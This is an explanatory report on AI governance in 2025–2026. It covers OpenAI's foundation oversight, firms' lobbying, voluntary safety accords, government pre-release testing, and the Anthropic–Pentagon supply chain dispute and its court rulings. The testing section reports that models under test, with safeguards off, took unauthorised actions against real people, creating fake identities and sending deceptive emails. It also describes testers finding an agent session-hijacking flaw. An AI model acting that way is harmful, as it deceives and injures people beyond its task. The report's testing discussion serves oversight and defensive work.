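Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. One of them, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overruling themselves. OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined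 the Foundation's board in September 2026 and became a non-voting observer on the company's.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, nine months after OpenAI's directors took on their stricter safety duty, exposed another weakness. The duty binds directors, but they may never hear that executives answered a safety warning by pointing to the release schedule. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's rules the chief executive or his delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The safety committee can therefore step in only if it learns of a danger in time.

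A stock market listing would not by itself let new shareholders elect OpenAI's board, because the company needs the Foundation's approval to create most kinds of shares that vote on directors. But the market would then set a price for the Foundation's stake every trading day. If the Foundation still owns 26%, its stake is worth about $325 billion at OpenAI's latest reported valuation. A safety decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost the Foundation over $32 billion, more than the $25 billion it has committed to health and other causes.

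### Whether a mission serves the country

The professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government that the governance structures of OpenAI and Anthropic affect how each firm treats government work. OpenAI can present a Pentagon contract as income for its charitable parent. Anthropic's trust exists to govern the company and takes no profit from it, so Anthropic has to justify a contract by its mission of safe AI. This account of their incentives is plausible, but the founders' beliefs could explain the firms' choices equally well.

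A mission helps the country most clearly when it stops a firm from profiting at the public's expense. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos in April 2026, although this may also have protected its reputation. But a mission can also excuse the pursuit of profit. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. That belief may be correct, but it could justify almost any profitable launch. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier AI on its own.

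A company mission that conflicts with the government's wishes may or may not conflict with the national interest. Suppose a military use of a model would make Americans $3 billion better off and people elsewhere $5 billion worse off. Directors who interpreted a promise to benefit humanity as counting everyone equally would refuse, against the national interest. By contrast, refusing to help officials spy on political opponents would serve the national interest.

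A firm's mission sometimes conflicts with both profit and the government's wishes, as when the firm turns down a lucrative contract that officials want it to accept. Shareholders and officials then both press the firm to take it, and the firm depends on its charter to resist them. Founders with secure voting control can maintain a refusal whether or not it is wise, and the public elected neither them nor the trustees. The trust has at least looked for relevant expertise. When it appointed a trustee with a background in international affairs, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said it needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition.

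### What firms asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan for American AI policy. It published 10,068 replies. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely, including 16 from large technology companies, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the full set. The model assigned each comment up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk", and discarded 485 comments as too vague, unserious or off-topic.

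The researchers' close reading of company submissions is stronger evidence than Gemini's labels. In a trial comparison, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 99% of commenters' types and 85% of their outlooks, but both models could have been wrong where they agreed. The researchers also instructed Gemini to label comments as hawkish if they stressed American leadership in a global race, so a firm could get the label by using fashionable language. They counted trade associations as civil society, which may have made the public's views look closer to industry's than they were.

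Those submissions show that firms agreed on American leadership and mostly wanted light regulation, but each tended to ask for things that suited its business:

| Firm | What it asked for | Its commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | No export limits on open models | Releases open models |
| Amazon | Faster permits and more power supply | Runs data centres |
| Microsoft | Wider use of American AI in defence and intelligence | Sells classified cloud services |
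| Anthropic | Required tests for national security risks, and tighter export controls | Sells closed models and competes with Chinese developers |

A policy that a firm lobbies for can serve the firm and still be good policy. Anthropic's position is the hardest to explain by profit alone, because the mandatory tests it supports would apply to Anthropic too, although the tighter export controls it favors would slow its Chinese rivals. Venture capital firms wanted the least regulation. Andreessen Horowitz argued for punishing people who misuse AI instead of restricting developers, and True Ventures wanted limits on developers' liability, which would leave the public with more of the cost of an accident.

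Civil society groups asked for enforceable rights, bias audits and ways to seek redress. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination. Carvão and colleagues found that the two sides even defined safety differently. Companies treated it mainly as a technical property of a system, while civil society groups also asked whom the system was safe for.

### State laws and campaign money

OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Google wanted it for state laws that affect frontier models. A single set of rules would spare firms, especially small ones, the cost of complying with as many as fifty. But if Congress removed state rules without passing adequate rules of its own, the public would lose protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed in its comment to the work that state legislatures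 had already begun.

Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

The industry also put money into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger safeguards. These sums are small compared with the money at stake. A policy that cut the cost of OpenAI's chip and data centre commitments by 0.1% would save the company over six times what Leading the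 Future started with.

Money does not guarantee success, however, as the victories of anti-data-centre governors in Texas and Georgia showed.

### Rivalry with China and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that AI firms use rivalry with China to win favours from the government. It says talk of an arms race brings them public support, makes calls for accountability look like threats to the national interest, and helps them seem too important to fail. Opponents of a federal data protection law and of the antitrust reforms that Congress considered in 2022 also cited rivalry with China. OpenAI has called wider rights to train AI on copyrighted work a matter of national security. Glickman, Kak and Myers West add that protecting national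 monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

AI Now also points to officials who came from the industry. Michael Kratsios, formerly of the AI company Scale AI, became head of the White House office that ran the consultation. Such moves create a risk of capture but don't prove that it has happened, since governments need people who understand AI. A policy that matches what firms requested doesn't prove capture either. The White House had called for removing barriers to American AI leadership in January 2025, before it asked for comments.

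Defenders of the firms can reply that the rivalry is real, since China produces many notable models with state support, and that the government needs the firms' expertise. The rivalry has also sometimes led to policies that hurt American companies. AI Now itself reports that limits on chip exports closed off a large market and angered Nvidia and Oracle.

This reply answers the claim that the threat is invented, but firms can still use a real threat as a pretext for seeking a particular favour. Whether a copyright exemption is justified depends on how much it would help American developers against Chinese ones, and on what authors would lose. Officials can learn from disputes between firms. On open models, for example, Meta and Anthropic each have a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's case. Federal override is harder to judge this way because large developers and venture investors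 mostly want the same thing, so the government has more need of experts whose income does not depend on the answer.

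## Voluntary commitments and government testing

A voluntary commitment is a firm's public promise that no court or agency can enforce as such. In a contract, each side owes the other something, and a court can make a party that breaks it pay for the damage. A legal rule binds a firm whether or not the firm has agreed to it. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general resembles a contract because either side can take a dispute to court. If OpenAI had made the same promises in a blog post instead, the attorney general could not have sued merely because the company broke them.

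A voluntary commitment can still have legal consequences for a firm. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a firm that advertises an outside audit it never commissioned could face penalties. It could avoid the penalties by announcing that it had dropped the audit.

### Why a firm might keep its word

In the earlier release example, the firm comes out $1 billion ahead by releasing early. Suppose it has publicly promised to wait. If it breaks the promise, it may lose customers, employees and the goodwill of officials, but only if someone finds out. The firm keeps its word if that loss, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is more than $1 billion. At a 10% chance of discovery, the loss must exceed $10 billion. Concern for its reputation is therefore more likely to make a firm keep a promise to publish test results than a promise to guard its model weights, because anyone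 can see whether it has published the results.

Firms may also keep their promises in order to prevent legislation. Leading labs were cooperating with the White House partly to "avoid more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). This motive weakens when legislation looks unlikely. It is also weaker for a single firm than for the industry, because a firm that breaks a promise keeps the profit, while any law passed in response burdens its rivals too.

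When competitors make the same promise, each is under less pressure to release first, but breaking the promise becomes more profitable because a firm that releases alone has the new market to itself. Each firm therefore needs a way to check on the others.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven American companies, intended to ensure that their AI products were safe before release, as the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) reported. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights, reporting what their models could and could not do, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.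 The promises were meant to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

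The 52% average reflects what companies disclosed publicly, so it does not mean that they broke half their promises. A firm that had excellent security but disclosed nothing about it would score zero on security, and firms have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. A firm could also earn credit for a written policy that its staff ignored. The scores do show that, two years on, outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its word. They cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did, because some would have tested their models anyway.

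### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, he too turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The name refers to AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

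The Accord's signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control and audit, which are set out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

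| Layer | Purpose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Track models' dangerous abilities and behaviour, and keep them from hacking other systems | Plan announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
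| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any faults | First review by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

The wording on the board committees is the loosest. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

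The companies also keep control over the content of these promises. The minimum standards due in January are internal. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits, regulators oversee the accounting standards, and an auditor who approves false accounts can be punished. An AI auditor working under the Accord has no comparable protection from a client who wants a favourable report.

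*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the six companies already followed some of these practices. It adds that existing controls do not always work, citing the Hugging Face break-in. If the Accord improves safety, it will probably be more by having people other than their designers test internal controls than by introducing those controls.

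### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A moral obligation of this kind gives no one a right to sue and carries no legal penalty. Mascellino notes that the Accord imposes no new regulatory requirements, and TechSpot found no mention of consequences for a company that fails to comply. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

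The participants drew different conclusions from that clause. Amodei called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. If firms believe Sacks's view will prevail in the White House, the threat of a law gives them less reason to keep their promises.

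The administration has set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to follow up on the promises. It adopted its charter on 15 October and then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate corrections. One of them, the Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so any punishment would have to come from powers the government already had. One of these is the Federal Trade Commission's power to police deceptive business practices, and the commission's chairman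 also helps lead the task force.

By early December no deadline had passed, and the companies had mostly produced a timetable. OpenAI had gone further by starting a pilot on 16 November in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for working on site, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The pilot resembles the external audit in the Accord, and its publication rules go beyond what the Accord requires.

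### Who can stop a release

Under the Accord, nobody outside a company can stop it from releasing a model. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The Accord does not require the company to hold the model back in the meantime. Directors can overrule managers, but they could already do that before September 2026. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who overrule him.

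The safety committee of OpenAI's Foundation can stop a release, but that power comes from the company's 2025 restructuring. The government can also act without the Accord. The Commerce Department did not need Anthropic's consent when it restricted access to the company's Fable 5 in June 2026.

Some supporters of self-regulation want a stronger industry body. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts that Clayton will encourage the six companies to create one. Clayton once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Nguyen thinks an AI equivalent could work, but warns that nobody will trust the six companies if they judge themselves by their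 own definition of safety. He would include hospitals, banks and public-interest groups, and have a national laboratory help decide what to measure.

The Accord lacks FINRA's compulsory membership. The law requires most American brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. An AI developer that disliked its industry body's decisions could leave, unless Congress made membership compulsory.

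### Testing by the US government

Government testing can give the state its own knowledge of a model, instead of leaving it to rely on the developer's account. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of this work. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the Accord, were not among the five developers with agreements at that point.

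The agreements let CAISI test models before public release. Developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps testers tell whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is unable to do so or only trained to refuse. If it is only trained to refuse, a user who gets past the safeguards can get the answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with weapons knowledge that the company's own staff may not see.

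By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST gave the total but not the results, so the public cannot tell how many evaluations found serious problems. The announcement describes information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", but includes no duty to publish or power to delay a launch.

CAISI can speak more freely about models it does not need permission to test, because it does not risk losing access to them. In September 2025, for example, it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

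A second American arrangement gives the government longer access to some models but provides the public with less information. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies for early access to their most capable models. An early draft would reportedly have made this compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the final order disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for a model. The order also gave CAISI no role. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, would not discuss the omission with Axios' *AI+ Government*.

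Leading companies accepted a framework for these reviews at the White House on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) pieces together the main terms from reports and people familiar with the talks. Developers may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, as close to launch-ready as possible. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified.

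Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Some smaller American developers fear that customers will treat a review as a seal of approval and avoid models without one. Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". His description would be accurate if firms believed that refusing a review would bring retaliation. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this is the case because the framework is secret.

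### Testing by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models but cannot regulate them, so it too depends on firms' consent. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results a few weeks after each launch. Publishing after launch gives the company time to fix faults first, but customers start using the model without knowing what the testers found.

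The clearest public evidence that testers' findings changed a product comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had access to unreleased safeguards and to models that would not refuse requests, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's defences against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that the two institutes' test attacks had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

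Both companies described better safeguards but no delayed launches. They also chose which examples to publish, and picked ones in which they had responded well. The examples are still useful evidence because they involve specific flaws that the companies' own staff had missed.

Testing can itself cause harm. For cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the UK institute deliberately gave models internet access and turned off important safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute disclosed the incidents and began building tighter network controls, which any organisation that tests models without their safeguards will need.

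### What voluntary access is worth

The best argument for these agreements is that they give governments information that no federal law yet requires American firms to disclose. Proposals in Congress would make testing compulsory, but passing a law takes time and models change every few months. Testers may also get more from cooperation than from a legal demand, because willing engineers can explain how a safeguard works and build a special version of a model for the test.

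The exchange benefits the firms too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that no private company can match the government's classified intelligence or its expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Officials need a check on what firms tell them, because a developer may play down dangers or exaggerate what its model can do. Frontier labs "have economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", an expert told Axios.

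However, a firm can withdraw its cooperation when it becomes expensive. If a new model would bring in $12 billion a year, a 30-day delay would cost about $1 billion in sales and a 90-day delay about $3 billion. The loss is smaller if the review runs while the firm is preparing the launch. The June order originally provided for a 90-day review, which was cut to 30 days without the companies having to withdraw from anything. Politico called the cut "the AI industry’s latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

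Because companies can withdraw their cooperation, a testing institute that publishes a damaging report risks getting the next model later, or with less information about how it works. This gives the institute a reason to be tactful even if no company has threatened it. Reviewing models only when they are nearly ready for launch makes the problem worse, because that is when a firm has the most to lose from a finding that calls for major changes.

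A firm that sells to governments would be reluctant to refuse cooperation openly, because that would attract attention. It could more easily keep the agreement but hand over a model a week before launch instead of a month, or hand it over with its safeguards still on. Officials would notice, but the public has not seen the August framework and would be unlikely to find out.

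## Military contracts and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract gives a government more control over a firm than a voluntary commitment does, because the government can refuse to pay for work that falls short. In 2026 this approach broke down for a frontier model when Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on how the armed forces could use Claude.

### How a contract aligns a supplier with the state

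Suppose an army orders 100,000 pairs of boots at $150 a pair. The $15 million gives the manufacturer a reason to do work that it might not do out of patriotism. The contract requires each boot to keep water out for eight hours. Inspectors soak a sample from each batch, and the army does not pay for batches that leak, so even a manufacturer that cares only about money will make good boots. If the war ends, the army can cancel the rest of the order, because American government contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience if it pays for work already done.

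A buyer has less influence over a supplier with many other customers. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, awarded in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its sales pace in the third quarter of 2026. The share was larger when the agreement began, because the company was much smaller. Even so, a manufacturer that sells half its boots to the army is far more likely to accept a new condition than Anthropic is.

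### Why a contract for a model leaves so much open

A contract for boots works because the army knows what boots are for. A general-purpose model might translate intercepted messages, plan fuel deliveries and compare possible targets. A contract can't list every such use in advance, so it needs a general rule. It can allow everything except a few forbidden uses, or it can allow "any lawful use", which gives the government the residual control right over how it uses the model.

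A short list of forbidden uses still leaves room for argument, and someone has to decide the disputed cases, possibly in the middle of an operation. For example, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans may or may not stop an analyst from searching the location records of 10,000 people, bought legally from a data broker, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons may or may not cover a drone whose operator has two seconds to approve each strike.

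An AI developer also differs from a supplier of ordinary equipment, such as boots, because its training choices affect which requests its product will carry out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and forbids certain uses in its usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy for Pentagon work, but the effects of training remain in the model wherever it runs.

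The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives that training more weight. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom, and has blocked it from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Such a model may still refuse a soldier's request that an "any lawful use" contract term permits.

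The Pentagon can test a model before using it, as it does with Claude, but the tests cover only a sample of the requests that soldiers will make. If a model carries out all of 3,000 randomly chosen test requests, the Pentagon can be about 95% confident that the model would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 similar requests. A force that made 100,000 requests a day could still face up to 100 refusals a day. Requests in a new kind of operation might not resemble the test requests.

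### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon had lost an AI supplier before. Project Maven, which it began in 2017, used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter objecting to the work, and some resigned. That June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it withdrew in 2025.

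Google's managers had wanted the work, but employees whose skills the company could not easily replace refused it. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir. In 2022 it gave Google a share of a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, so Google did not lose the Pentagon's later business by refusing one military project. But Maven's software did one narrow job, and the Pentagon could do without Google more easily than without a general-purpose model built into many of its systems.

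### From cooperation to an ultimatum

Anthropic was generally willing to do military work. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the company obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

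The Pentagon worked under these terms until autumn 2025, when it discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. Officials then told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that a better model might remove. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would grow stronger as models improve.

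On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael were already exchanging draft terms by email, and continued until early March. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a forbidden use. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer would see it as having to wait on the phone for a supplier's permission.

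Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

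Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

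### The two designations

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from specified government work. On 3 March Hegseth issued two against Anthropic. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its national security systems. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law that lets federal agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracted work. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

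Congress designed both laws to deal with foreign threats, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The government had never publicly designated a company under § 3252. The only public use of the 2018 law was in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and covered only intelligence contracts.

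Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because the 2018 law sends disputes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

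After these early rulings, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could use Claude, except in their work for the Pentagon.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth's January order covered every AI supplier. Google, OpenAI and xAI had each received a Pentagon agreement in July 2025, with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. In February 2026, xAI agreed to all lawful uses of its Grok model in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Google reportedly agreed in April to classified use for any lawful government purpose.

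These deals kept some limits. The excerpt OpenAI published from its contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safety systems. Google's agreement reportedly states that the company's models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful decisions.

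In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business he had lost. Still, OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's in one clear way. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control, and the law allowed it, OpenAI's limit would relax too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change it.

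### The August ruling in California

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement were all unlawful. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The Pentagon had worked with the company for two years under the same two restrictions and praised its product. It raised no supply chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute, and it acted against Anthropic the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

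Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply. In his memorandum, Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have told him that this was impossible. Once the Pentagon installs a model, the company cannot see it, change it or shut it down, and any replacement goes through new tests first. The government did not dispute this evidence. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

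Lin also based her ruling for Anthropic on the statute itself. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon must also consider less intrusive measures before it designates a company, and she found no sign that it had done so. Pentagon rules require the undersecretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had done that himself while negotiating the contract.

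The Pentagon's conduct also undermined its case. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying a product he soon called a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. It is hard to see why the Pentagon would sign a new contract with a company it suspected of sabotage, even though people do negotiate with companies they distrust.

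The government won on some points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had overstepped the constitutional separation of powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The September ruling in Washington

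On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work as needed.

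The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting tighter regulation of AI. The judges also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. They left it to the president and the defence secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

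The government had argued that it was also worried about restrictions beyond the two already known. At the May hearing, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This concern is reasonable because Anthropic replaces its models every few months. A contract could partly address it by fixing the restrictions for its term and letting the Pentagon refuse any new version.

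Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", while Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Four judges have now ruled on the merits of a designation, two for Anthropic and two for the government.

### Why the courts reached different results

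The courts applied different laws. Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", while § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks is hardly an adversary in the ordinary sense, but it is easier to argue that the company manipulates how the model works.

That argument depends on how broadly "manipulate" applies. Congress put the word at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that manipulation must be similarly hostile. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. If a restriction added in training counts as manipulation, every major AI developer poses a supply chain risk, because all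 of them train their models to refuse some requests. Suppliers would then have to rely on the law's other conditions for protection, which are that an exclusion must be necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The two laws also treat notice differently. Under § 4713, an agency that finds an urgent threat to national security can act first and give the supplier a hearing afterwards. The D.C. Circuit accepted that later hearing as fair. Lin saw no urgency that could excuse the Pentagon from warning an American company before acting under § 3252.

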